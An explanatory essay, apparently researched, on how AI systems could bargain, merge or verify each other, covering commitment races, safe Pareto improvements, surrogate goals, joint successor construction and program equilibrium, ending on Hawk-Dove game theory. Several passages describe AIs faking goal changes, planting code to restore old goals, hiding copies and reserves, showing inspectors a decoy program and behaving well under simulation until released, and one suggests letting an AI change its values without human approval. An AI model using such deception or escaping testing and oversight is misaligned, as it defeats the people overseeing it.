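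As in the earlier version of Chicken, each agent gains by visibly committing first, so it may commit before it has thought the matter through or found out what the other is doing. This is often called a *commitment race*. In its research agenda on safe Pareto improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each build a successor bound to demand 60% of a disputed resource. Verifying what the other has built takes time, so each may lock in its demand before learning that the other has done the same.

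They could try to avoid this by making their commitments conditional, for example by demanding 60% unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible demand. The agenda points out that an opponent could exploit such an AI by making a high demand and waiting for it to back down. An AI that foresees this may keep its commitment unconditional.

Two AIs could block a merger in the same way if each bound itself before talks began to reject any successor that gave it less than a 60% share.

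### Making disagreement less costly

Another approach changes what happens when bargaining fails, rather than the bargaining itself. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, explain why a simple compromise may not be available. Suppose two drivers in Chicken consider tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If each expects the other to swerve anyway, they disagree about what would happen without the coin, and neither sees a benefit in tossing it. Even a driver who privately expects a crash has a reason to claim otherwise, because admitting it would weaken their bargaining position.

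A safe Pareto improvement avoids this problem by leaving everyone at least as well off as they would have been in the original game, however that game would have gone. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduce the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each country leaves the decision to a trusted representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army.

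An army is always worth having, since a country with one can invade a country without one, which gives the invader 5 and the victim −5. So the representatives will raise armies whatever else they do, and if both demand the desert, their countries will go to war and each will get −3.

The countries now instruct their representatives not to raise armies. If both representatives then demand the desert, there is no war, and the outcome is actually worth 1 to each country. But the countries also tell their representatives to treat this outcome as if it were as bad as war, for instance by tying their pay to a value of −3.

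| Decision about the desert | Value with armies | Value the representatives go by without armies | Real value to the countries without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand it | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both refrain | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The second column of numbers describes the same game as the first from the representatives' point of view, so they should act without armies just as they would have acted with them. If Aliceland's representative would have bullied the other into giving way, it still will. The only change is that a clash of demands no longer leads to war. Neither country needs to know how likely a clash was, or to say what a fair division of the desert would be.

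The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option if another is better whatever the other side does. It also assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the units of the payoffs. Each country's instruction must also depend on the other country giving the matching instruction. Otherwise, Aliceland could secretly tell its representative to raise an army and invade an undefended neighbour.

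In the journal version of their paper, Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the representatives have no conflicting interests of their own. A representative who secretly cared about Aliceland's real payoff would have no reason to fear a clash and would always demand the desert. Two AIs that built successors to play this game would have to show each other that the successors really treated a harmless clash as a war.

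#### Payments

Many games have no harmless outcome that can replace the harmful one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore also let the players make payments. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 in a crash and 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose this by default, because swerving always gives a higher payoff.

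The drivers replace the game with one they play on paper. Each writes "dare" or "swerve", and they have bound themselves to act on the result so that every payoff moves halfway towards 5. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and receives a payment of 3, so their payoffs are 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery in which they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, which gives each an expected payoff of −2 instead of −9.

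Every payoff changes by the same rule, so each driver has the same reasons to dare or swerve in the paper game as in the original. But each driver is now better off under every result except their own best one. In tests on randomly generated games, payments made safe improvements considerably more common and larger. The crash doesn't disappear entirely, though, and the drivers must make binding promises about what they will do once they see the result.

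#### Surrogate goals

An AI could also protect itself from threats by adopting a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal intended to attract threats that would otherwise target something it really cares about. Suppose the thumbtack maker demands some matter and threatens to melt 40 paperclips if the paperclip maker refuses. The thumbtack maker would lose 3 thumbtacks by carrying out the threat. The paperclip maker gives in 70% of the time, so it loses an average of 12 paperclips to threats that the thumbtack maker carries out.

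The paperclip maker now builds a successor that still values paperclips but hates a certain blue cube existing slightly more than it hates losing 40 paperclips. The thumbtack maker can make the cube by giving up one thumbtack. It will prefer to threaten the successor with the cube, because the successor is just as likely to give in and carrying out the threat means giving up fewer thumbtacks. If the successor refuses, the thumbtack maker makes the cube and all the paperclips survive.

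The thumbtack maker still gets the matter 70% of the time, so its bargaining power hasn't changed. The successor's rate of giving in to threats against the cube has to be set carefully, because the thumbtack maker might go back to threatening paperclips if the rate were lower, and the paperclip maker would have made itself easier to exploit if it were higher.

Miller and colleagues describe a similar trick without this calibration. An AI that wants more paperclips and expects to meet hostile agents gives itself an enormous aversion to green ones. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal. This would work against enemies that only wanted to do harm, but an enemy that wanted something from the AI could use the aversion to extract far more than before.

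### Would each agent accept a safe improvement?

If everyone adopts the same safe improvement, nobody ends up worse off than under the original strategies. An agent might still decline if it feared that being willing to soften a conflict would encourage others to demand more. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, worked out conditions under which each agent would choose to take part.

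In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to both. If the assistants can't agree, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Each assistant is confident that the other will yield, so each insists on its owner's favourite slot, and the meeting doesn't happen.

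Now suppose each assistant submits a program that can read the other's. A *renegotiation program* makes the same demand as before, but if the other program can also renegotiate and their demands clash, it looks for a better outcome that both programs accept. Here both might accept the third slot.

The assistants could disagree about the fallback, just as they disagreed about the slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues address part of this problem by letting each program specify a set of fallbacks it would accept. If the two sets overlap, a rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there would be better for everyone. Otherwise, both programs keep their original demands. Each set can also depend on the other program, so that an agent doesn't offer a modest fallback to a partner who would have accepted one that gave the agent more.

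The conditions are demanding:

- The programs can read each other's code exactly and recognise programs of the right form.
- The agents choose their programs independently, without seeing the others' choices first.
- Everyone knows everyone else's payoffs.
- Each agent is certain that others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding certain modest fallbacks to its set.
- An agent that expects to do equally well with or without a fallback includes it.

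Under these conditions, each agent is willing to use a program that guarantees it at least its worst payoff on the Pareto frontier. In the meeting example, both efficient slots are worth at least 1 to each owner, so each owner is guaranteed at least 1. The third slot is a safe fallback because it gives the other owner no more than yielding would have, so an assistant gains nothing by making a tougher demand in the hope of ending up there.

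The guarantee is most useful when conflict is worse than surrender. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs negotiating over the values of a joint successor. A demands half of the successor's values. B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but when these clash, both attempt a takeover without the device, which avoids the worst result.

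In the $100 game, the same guarantee doesn't help. Any division of the money is efficient, including one that gives an agent $0, so an agent's worst efficient payoff is the same as what it gets if the talks fail. Two agents that both insist on $80 could still get nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in games with partly conflicting interests, their conditions can't guarantee an agent more than its worst efficient payoff, even if the agents renegotiate repeatedly.

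#### What remains unresolved

The Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé worked on the proof, wants to relax several of the proof's conditions, including the assumption that agents commit independently. An agent that moves first may be able to influence what others do, as in a commitment race. The Center's agenda reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument holds without this assumption, but its author still wants to check this more precisely.

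The assumption that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate is also questionable. The argument for it is that bargaining harder against a willing agent would be self-defeating, because that agent can withdraw its fallback from anyone who does so. But agents may set their demands using crude information, such as whether an opponent uses safe improvements at all. The published program also offers its fallback too freely, which leaves it open to exploitation. According to the agenda, this should be easy to fix by attaching conditions to the offer, but the fix still needs a formal check.

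A harder problem is that agents may demand more when they know that failed bargaining will do little harm, much as people with insurance may take more risks. Suppose an AI demands 60% of a resource whether or not its opponent has agreed to a safe improvement. The opponent loses nothing by agreeing, since the demand is the same either way. But if the AI had known from the start that the opponent would refuse, it might have demanded only 50%. Its hope that failure would do little harm has made real conflict more likely if the opponent refuses. Researchers disagree about whether a good safe improvement must rule this out. If it must, an AI may need to adopt its surrogate goal before it makes any other decisions about bargaining.

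Early decisions by developers could also prevent an AI from ever adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might forbid the AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs might then kill everyone who could give that approval. The agenda suggests allowing an exception for surrogate goals when the AI has no way to consult people.

### Safe improvements and mergers

To merge, two AIs have to agree on a share for each of them. With a safe improvement, they can still disagree about shares and about who would win a fight, as long as they agree on a less harmful way for bargaining to fail. This requires much less agreement, although they may still argue over which improvement to use. The benefits are also smaller. In the universe of paperclips and thumbtacks, replacing the war with a simulated one would save the fifth of everything that fighting destroys. The winner would then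 make 150 of its own product, so on average the AIs would make 90 paperclips and 60 thumbtacks, while a merger could give them 100 of each.

Safe improvements need nearly as much trust as a merger. An AI that loses a simulated war would still be tempted to start a real one, for the same reason the losers of a lottery would. The AIs could prevent this by handing their resources to a joint successor before the simulation and letting the result determine the successor's goals. They wouldn't need to agree on the odds or choose between the Nash solution and a 60-40 split. But they would have to trust the simulation, and each would need proof that the other had handed over everything.

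## Can an agent prove what it values and that it will not change back?

Two AIs that have agreed on a compromise still have to convince each other that they mean it. The paperclip maker would do best by only pretending to merge while the thumbtack maker merged in good faith. Miller and colleagues argue more generally that an AI would rather fake a change of goals than make one, because a real change will sometimes lead it to act against its original goals. Other agents know this and will look for evidence that is hard to fake.

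### Building a successor where both can watch

Joint construction is meant to provide this evidence. The AIs agree on a design, build the successor where both can watch, gradually hand over their resources to it, and then shut down.

Dai thought in 2008 that a new AI would be much easier to check than a running one, but gave no reasons. There are some good ones. An AI that has been running for years can show an inspector any program it likes, and the inspector then has to work out whether that program really controls the AI's factories and weapons. With a new machine, the inspector can see the empty hardware and watch the program being installed.

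The builders can also choose a program that is easy to check, and the AIs can reject any design that lacks a proof they can both follow. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because it only rules out a general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will behave in a given way, and the AIs need a proof for just one program.

#### Flaws in the design

An AI that watches the construction can confirm which program was installed, but not what that program will do. Suppose the thumbtack maker is the better designer and proposes a successor that behaves as promised until it controls both galaxies, then makes only thumbtacks. The paperclip maker could watch every line of the program being installed and still not detect the deception.

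A proof would help only if it covered the hardware as well as the program and established the right property. Someone would have to define "paperclip" in terms the successor can apply to the world, and a small error in that definition could ruin the deal even if the proof were valid. The weaker designer might therefore insist on a simpler successor it fully understands, even if that successor would make fewer of both objects. If the successor were a trained neural network, the AIs would also have to understand such networks well enough to prove things about them.

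#### The handover

An AI that transfers its resources first seems to risk losing them if the other AI doesn't follow. Dai proposed designing the successor so that neither AI loses by going first. If the thumbtack maker fails to hand over its resources, the successor acts exactly as the paperclip maker would have, and vice versa. It pursues the compromise only if both AIs transfer their resources.

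This works well with a gradual handover. Suppose each AI owns 50 units of matter and they take turns transferring one unit at a time to a joint successor. After each has transferred 30, the thumbtack maker stops. The successor now holds 60 units and works for the paperclip maker, which still has 20. The thumbtack maker has 20 units left to fight against their combined 80. If it had stopped after the first exchange, it would have had 49 against 51. It never comes out ahead by stopping, and the longer it waits to stop, the more it loses.

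However, the successor has to recognise which AI broke off, and each could blame the other or claim that a message was lost. Some assets also don't come in units. For example, an AI may have an alliance with a third party that may not accept the successor as a partner.

Shutting down also looks dangerous, because each AI would like the other to go first. This is less of a problem if the AIs have handed over the computers they run on along with their other resources, because the successor can then switch both AIs off.

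#### Hidden copies and reserves

Neither the monitored site nor the fallback rule would reveal what an AI has kept elsewhere. For example, an AI in our galaxy sees the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, as it was 2.5 million years ago. Suppose the thumbtack maker owns 60 units, declares 50, and leaves a copy of itself in charge of the other 10. The successor would then share the universe with an agent that has its agreed share of the compromise and wants more.

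How much a hidden reserve matters depends on what a small force can do. If strength is proportional to size, a copy with 10 units is little threat to a successor with 100, but 10 units may be enough if a surprise attack could disable the successor. Joint construction is therefore safest where defence is easier than attack. In Dai's version, the AIs also transfer all their information, which could help the successor find hidden reserves, but a cheat would probably erase its records of them first.

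### Rewriting without a successor

In mutual rewriting, the AIs keep their own resources and bodies, so they avoid a dangerous handover. But each existing AI has to prove what it is running, a check that joint construction avoids, and has to keep proving it afterwards. For this reason, Dai's version relies on a trusted third party, and Dai asked who would fill that role when only two groups were left.

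A jointly built tool might help agents prove what they value. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs unwilling to reveal all their programming could let a program read their code and report only their utility functions. Two remaining groups could build such an inspector together. This would be a smaller project than building a successor, because the inspector needs no goals of its own and no control over resources.

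An inspector, however, can only report a change. If one group rewrote itself again the next day, somebody would have to stop it. A machine able to do that would have to be strong enough to defeat either group, so the two groups would be trusting it with about as much as they would trust a joint successor. A third AI with that much power might also charge for its services. The last two groups would probably do better to build a successor if they are minds that can, so Dai's question is a real obstacle mainly for minds that can't.

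#### When an AI would want to change its own goals

An AI would normally protect its utility function. If a paperclip maker considers switching to thumbtacks, it asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the answer is nearly always the one it already has. Miller and colleagues give three conditions that would probably hold in most of the exceptions:

- The AI expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it changes that function.
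- It cares about how other agents will interact with it.
- Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

They consider the first condition likely to be enough by itself, but they expect it to hold only when the other two do.

The first condition can be met because other agents may respond to an AI's goal itself. Changing the goal may therefore produce more paperclips, even though the AI could adopt the same new behavior while keeping its old goal. Suppose an AI promises Alice a reward for treating it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by paying her. Alice foresees this and doesn't bother treating it well. If the AI visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, she can believe its promise, and both are better off.

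Because of the second condition, an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would have no reason to change. Merging by self-modification is thus an option for AIs with near-equals, and one of them might lose interest if it became powerful enough relative to the others before the deal was done.

The third condition is the hardest to meet. An AI could show others its code, or rewrite itself so that its goals are easier to read. Miller and colleagues add that an AI's actions also reveal its goals, because hiding them would require it to keep acting against its own interests. An AI spread over many light-years would find it especially hard to coordinate the pretence.

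But past actions are weaker evidence about an agent that can rewrite itself, since it may have had different goals when it acted. Miller and colleagues reply that others could partly predict an AI's changes to its goals, because it makes them to influence how others treat it. This is only modestly reassuring, since it implies that the AI will try to look trustworthy, which a deceiver would do too.

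The power to change one's goals also weakens reputation, the usual reason for keeping promises that nobody can enforce. An AI that cheated someone could win back everyone's trust by visibly making itself honest, so it would have less to lose by cheating. An AI that declined to make itself honest would look suspicious. Miller and colleagues compare this to having a magic spell that would force you to tell the truth on a first date. If your date knew you could cast it, they would wonder why you hadn't.

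### Changing back

Even a real change of goals might not last. Before sincerely adopting the common utility function, an AI could plant something that would later restore its old goals, and it could still pass every inspection. Miller and colleagues imagine a computer virus hidden near the AI's code. The virus would have to restore the old goals against the AI's will, because by then the AI would really value both paperclips and thumbtacks.

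The new AI and its partner therefore both want to find any virus the old AI may have planted. Miller and colleagues predict that AIs with many different goals would spend resources looking for such traps in themselves. In the short story that opens their paper, an AI can't rule out that its past self planted one and then erased the memory. It briefly considers destroying itself to be safe, then decides that the danger is too small to justify that.

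The search makes rewriting less attractive because it uses up resources and can never fully reassure the partner, who will therefore offer less in return. A newly built successor has the advantage of starting without a past, but a designer could plant the same kind of trap in it.

#### A second change that nobody forced

An agreement can also fail without cheating. In another example from Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance and change their utility functions to weight both products equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals.

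To see why they might accept, suppose a war would leave the universe with 50 paperclips and 50 thumbtacks, while joining the third AI would produce 150 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The shared utility function values war at (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × 50) = 50 and joining at 0.5 × 150 = 75, so both allies agree to love thumbtacks and hate paperclips. The former paperclip maker has accepted two changes that each looked good by the utility function it had at the time, and it now wants to eliminate paperclips, the only thing it originally cared about.

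A joint successor with the same weights would have accepted the same offer. Shutting down the originals stops them from going back on the deal, but it also leaves no agent to argue for paperclips.

Miller and colleagues propose that when the paperclip maker first changed its utility function, it should have protected itself by adding a rule against any later change that would leave it worse off by the original one. If the rule allowed any change that would produce more paperclips, the AI could drop thumbtacks the next day. The thumbtack maker would be safer if the rule barred changes that would leave the AI worse off by any of its past utility functions, including the shared one.

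In the example, however, the rule forces the allies into a war that leaves 50 thumbtacks instead of 150. The thumbtack maker might ask for a larger weight in return for accepting that risk. But the rule might prevent the threat altogether if the third AI could read the rule and preferred the existing alliance to a war.

### Programs that read each other

Two AIs might get many of the benefits of a merger just by reading each other's programs. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*. Each player submits a program, which reads the other player's program and then chooses a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

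The simplest example is CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues explain in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) why two CliqueBots are in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 3, while a player who submits any other program faces a defector and gets at most 1. Dai's game with the construction service relies on the same mechanism.

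CliqueBot is very fragile, since one extra space in the opponent's code makes it defect. Two groups that both wanted to cooperate but wrote slightly different CliqueBots would fight. A looser test of the wording is too lenient. In a 2026 interview with Caspar Oesterheld on the podcast AXRP, Filan, the host, recalled a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a statement that it would cooperate. Filan doubted that this quite made sense, but thought crude checks could be better than nothing for a program that can't do much computing.

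#### Simulation and proof

A better program would respond to what its opponent does, not to how its opponent's code is written. The obvious method is to run the opponent's program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, each run starts another, and neither program ever finishes.

Oesterheld's solution, published in 2019, is a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 1%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations averages about 100 steps. It ends when one simulated program cooperates without simulating its opponent, and each program above it then copies that move. A program that always defects can exploit this 1% of the time, but its average payoff is (0.01 × 5) + (0.99 × 1) = 1.04, far below the 3 it could get by cooperating.

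With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations almost doubles at every level. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) compares this growth to a hydra. One remedy is to give all the programs the same random signal, so that they stop simulating at the same level.

Programs can also cooperate on the basis of proof. DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as the proof system never proves anything false.

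Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove. The reason is related to Löb's theorem, which says roughly that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. Their code guarantees that if this statement has a short enough proof, it is true, and a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length then shows that such a proof exists.

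*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports more surprises of this kind, including programs that seem certain to cooperate with each other but defect. For years, nobody knew how a match would end between DupocBot and its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved the outcome and checked the proof by computer. If experts struggle to predict what such short programs will do, an AI may find it much harder to predict what another AI's program will do.

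#### What inspection can achieve

Conditional commitments, which specify what each player will do given the others' commitments, can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. In 2010 Kalai and co-authors proved a *folk theorem* for such commitments, which is game theorists' term for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can occur in equilibrium. Any achievable outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could be sure of getting alone. The players commit to carrying out a joint plan that produces the outcome and to punishing anyone who hasn't made the matching commitment.

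In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defects gets at least 1. The players could both commit to a coin toss in which both cooperate on heads, while A defects and B cooperates on tails. A would get 4 on average and B would get 1.5. This is an equilibrium because B would get at most 1 by refusing. The same arrangement with the roles swapped is also an equilibrium. The players therefore still have to choose an agreement themselves, though inspection can enforce whichever one they choose.

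The programs can toss the coin without outside help. Each picks 0 or 1, and they treat matching numbers as heads. Neither program may see the other's number before picking, or it could choose the result. As long as one program picks at random, heads and tails are then equally likely, whatever the other does.

Slepnev and another contributor used this trick to test Dai's idea that reading source code and merging are equally powerful. They found that the two methods can produce the same outcomes in a single game, provided the merged machine can also randomise. But a merger also settles all later games, including ones that nobody foresaw, while a single exchange of programs does not.

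These results assume that each program sees exactly what the other is, which Duclaux and colleagues consider a strong assumption. In practice, one AI may only be able to question another, or may know only that they belong to the same family of models. The researchers therefore study programs that receive a set of probabilities for what the opponent might be. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. Partial inspection may therefore be useful, at least in a game this simple.

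### Revealing secrets on conditions

The 2010 folk theorem applies when the players know each other's payoffs. Private information is a separate problem, and the players' ability to prove what they know doesn't always solve it.

In an earlier example, A and B are dividing a prize of 100. Fighting is worth 50 to A, 35 to a tough B and 10 to a weak B, and A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is tough. A offers 10, so a tough B fights. Now suppose B also has a vulnerable base at one of two sites. If A strikes the right site, it gains 10 and B loses 20. If it strikes the wrong one, it loses 15. A won't strike on a guess, because on average it would lose 2.5.

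A tough B could let inspectors in to see how strong it is, but they would also see where the base is. A would raise its offer to 35 and then strike the base, leaving B with 15, so B would rather keep the inspectors out and fight for 35. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) uses a similar example of two countries to show that war can happen even when both sides can reveal everything.

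Their remedy is *conditional disclosure*. B's program reveals B's secrets only to a program committed to using them in an agreed way. In this example, A's program would have to offer 36 to a tough B and leave the base alone. A tough B then gets 36 instead of 35. A gets 64 from a tough B and 90 from a weak one, so its average rises from 74 to 79.6.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that agents with this ability can always reach an efficient outcome in equilibrium. The proof relies on several assumptions:

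- Agents can prove their private information to each other and can't fake it.
- Each agent's commitment can make both its actions and its disclosures depend on the commitments of the others.
- The agents start with the same probabilities for what each other's private information might be.
- They choose their commitments at the same time, without seeing the others' choices.
- They can all base their choices on one random signal that they trust.

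If an agent refuses to take part, the others punish it. They can do this because they share their secrets with each other but not with that agent. As in the 2010 theorem, there are many equilibria, including bad ones, so the agents still have to settle on the same one.

To show that programs could do this, DiGiovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's method. Their program usually reveals its private information and cooperates only if the others do the same, but with a small probability it does both regardless of what they do. This leaves it slightly open to exploitation. If the probability is 1%, a player could gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game by submitting a different program.

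#### Keeping secrets while being read

If B proves its commitment by showing A its whole program, A may be able to read the location of the base from the code before promising anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that an AI could keep its strategy and its secrets in separate parts and reveal only the strategy. Clifton also notes that if B could prove its strength without revealing anything else, ordinary disclosure might be enough.

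Their other suggestion is a secure box in which each AI puts a copy of itself. The copies can read each other completely but can't affect the outside world, and they report back only what the AIs' commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. DiGiovanni and Clifton stress that the box doesn't need to judge or mediate, because the agents make all the decisions. But somebody has to build it, and both AIs have to trust it with everything they know, so it would be an obvious thing to build jointly.

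Participants in an online discussion of mergers proposed a similar idea and raised some good objections to it. In their scenario, one AI has a secret military advantage and wants a larger share, but proving that it has the advantage would destroy the advantage. The other AI offers to agree on a procedure for checking the claim and commits to giving the first AI a larger share if the check succeeds. One objection is that even mentioning a secret advantage reveals some information. Another is that the advantage may be a way to cheat in commitments, so an AI that revealed it would give up what made the deal unsafe for its opponent.

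*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical for agents, and that different agents may implement commitments in incompatible ways. DiGiovanni and Clifton largely accept this and present their result as an ideal that neither human institutions nor AI systems can meet today. They also doubt that independently trained neural networks would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had worked together to make that possible.

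### Is the inspected program the real one?

All these methods depend on the inspected program being the one in control. When Clifton and colleagues suggested that AGIs could let each other inspect copies of themselves, a reader asked how anyone would know that a copy was real. An AI could build a peaceful version of itself for inspectors to study while a different version ran its army.

One of the post's authors agreed that the question was important and that overlooking it can make people too optimistic about inspection. The author knew of no paper on programs that read each other's code that really discussed how an agent could get enough evidence that the code it received was the other's actual code. The post had assumed that AGIs might solve this in ways people can't foresee. But AGIs might also find unforeseen ways to deceive each other, and the author wasn't sure which ability would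 grow faster.

That reply leaves the main question open. DiGiovanni and Clifton also list this problem as an obstacle but don't solve it. The proofs about program equilibrium show what would follow if agents could verify each other, but they aren't evidence that agents can.

Readers of the post suggested partial solutions. An AI could give others direct access to the machine it is communicating from, but that machine might hold only a modified copy of a more powerful system somewhere else. The access could also be dangerous for an AI that had no other copies. A trusted company could run the AI on its own servers and certify which program was in use, but this again requires a third party. Testing the copy by running it isn't reliable either, because a program that detects it is in a simulation can behave well until it gets out. For this reason, the random signal in DiGiovanni and Clifton's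 design doesn't reveal to a program how deep in a chain of simulations it is.

Freeman's procedure, in which an agent builds its replacement under the other side's supervision, is perhaps the best answer so far. Once the old agent has stopped running, nobody has to work out what program it ran. But an inspector would still have to establish that it had no hidden copies. The procedure therefore replaces the problem of verifying a program with that of accounting for physical resources, which may be easier but is still difficult.

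### When openness hurts

Even if agents could overcome all these difficulties, they might prefer to stay opaque. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that has to defend a castle. The castle is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AI will find out which. An attacker will leave the castle alone if it knows the castle is strong and destroy it if it knows the castle is weak. If the attacker is very unsure, it will raid the surrounding fields, which does much less damage than destroying the castle.

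If everyone knows that the AI can lie, the attacker ignores whatever it says about the castle and always raids. If everyone knows that it can't lie, it will say that the castle is strong whenever that is true. It could keep quiet about a weak castle, but the attacker will infer the weakness from its silence, because an AI with a strong castle would have said so. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

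Suppose losing the castle reduces the AI's utility by 100. An honest AI loses the castle half the time, so its average loss is 50. An AI that can lie is raided every time, so it does much better than the honest AI if the loss from a raid is 20, but worse if it is 60. In general, honesty hurts the AI when a raid is less than half as bad as losing the castle.

The AI in this example gains because the attacker can't infer anything from its silence. It doesn't deceive anyone, since the attacker ignores what it says. An honest AI could get the same result if it could bind itself, before learning how strong the castle is, never to discuss the castle's strength, even if the castle turned out to be strong. An AI that lets others read its whole program may not have this option, because they can see for themselves what it knows about the castle.

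Something similar can happen in bargaining. In the example with the prize of 100, suppose there is a 70% chance that B is tough. The low offer is then too risky, so A offers 35 to both types. If A could read B's program, it would still offer 35 to a tough B but only 10 to a weak one. A weak B would lose 25 by being transparent, and a tough B would gain nothing. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) similarly concludes that, in some equilibria, a party with private information is worse off for being able to prove what it knows. This applies to a broad class of cases in which the other party would use full information to drive it down to the least it would accept.

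An AI that expects to be weak therefore has a reason to avoid becoming readable, even if it doesn't plan to cheat. If it could bargain over the terms first, it might agree to inspection in return for a guaranteed share. But a stronger AI would have less reason to offer that guarantee, and refusing inspection could itself suggest weakness.

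## How does evolution produce both aggression and cooperation?

Animals can't sign treaties or read each other's programs, yet they seldom use their most dangerous weapons on members of their own species. In 1956 Julian Huxley gave the usual explanation, that more dangerous fighting would threaten the survival of the species. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price instead explained this restraint as a result of competition between individuals, in the paper that founded evolutionary game theory.

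### Fitness and stable strategies

An animal's *fitness* is the number of its offspring that survive to adulthood. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, argued that fitness can serve the same purpose as utility in theories of rational choice. Food, injury and wasted time all affect how many offspring an animal has, so they can be compared on a single scale. The animal doesn't have to reason about this, because a *strategy* here is an inherited rule of behaviour, and rules that lead to more offspring become more common.

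An *evolutionarily stable strategy* is one that a rare alternative can't displace once nearly everyone follows it. A strategy I is stable if, for every alternative J, one of these conditions holds:

- Against I, I does better than J.
- Against I, both do equally well, but against J, I does better than J.

Since J is rare, almost all opponents play I, so the strategy that does better against I usually does better overall. Meetings with J matter only when both strategies do equally well against I.

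### Hawks and Doves

The theory's best-known model has two strategies. A Hawk escalates until it wins or gets hurt, while a Dove displays without fighting and retreats if its opponent escalates. Suppose the prize adds 50 units of fitness and an injury subtracts 100. When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or get hurt, so each averages (50 − 100) / 2 = −25. Two Doves each have an even chance of the prize.

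| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to a Hawk** | −25 | 50 |
| **Payoff to a Dove** | 0 | 25 |

In a population of Doves, a single Hawk gets 50 from every contest while the Doves get 25, so Hawks spread. When nearly everyone plays Hawk, Hawks average −25 and a Dove gets 0, so Doves spread. When half the population plays Hawk, both strategies average 12.5 and neither spreads. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, showed that the stable share of Hawks equals the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury, as long as that loss is larger. The result is the same if each animal plays Hawk at random half the time.

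All the animals would be better off in a population of only Doves, where the average payoff would be 25. Selection doesn't produce that population because it acts on differences between rivals within a population, not on differences between populations. If a fraction *p* of the population plays Hawk, the average payoff is 25 − 50*p*², so each additional Hawk lowers it. But a Hawk does better than a Dove until *p* reaches one half, and other animals bear most of the harm it causes.

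The payoffs have the same structure as Chicken. If the prize is worth more than the loss from an injury, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. With a prize of 120, for example, a Hawk gets 120 from a Dove and averages 10 against another Hawk, so Hawk is better against either opponent. Everyone then plays Hawk and averages 10, although they would average 60 if everyone played Dove.

Animals can also respond to what their opponents do. In 1973 Maynard Smith and Price concluded that the stable strategy is to retaliate, which means displaying at first and escalating only if the opponent does. Two retaliators get 25 each, and a Hawk that attacks one averages −25. Gale and Eaves pointed out in 1975 that the same conditions allow a second stable outcome, a mixture of Hawks and "Bullies," which escalate but back down if the opponent fights back. Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that which outcome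 a species reaches depends on its history.

A population of retaliators is also not fully stable. With the payoffs above, Doves do just as well as retaliators as long as nobody escalates, so the share of Doves can rise by chance. Once Doves make up more than two-thirds of the population, Hawks can invade again.

### How ownership can settle a contest

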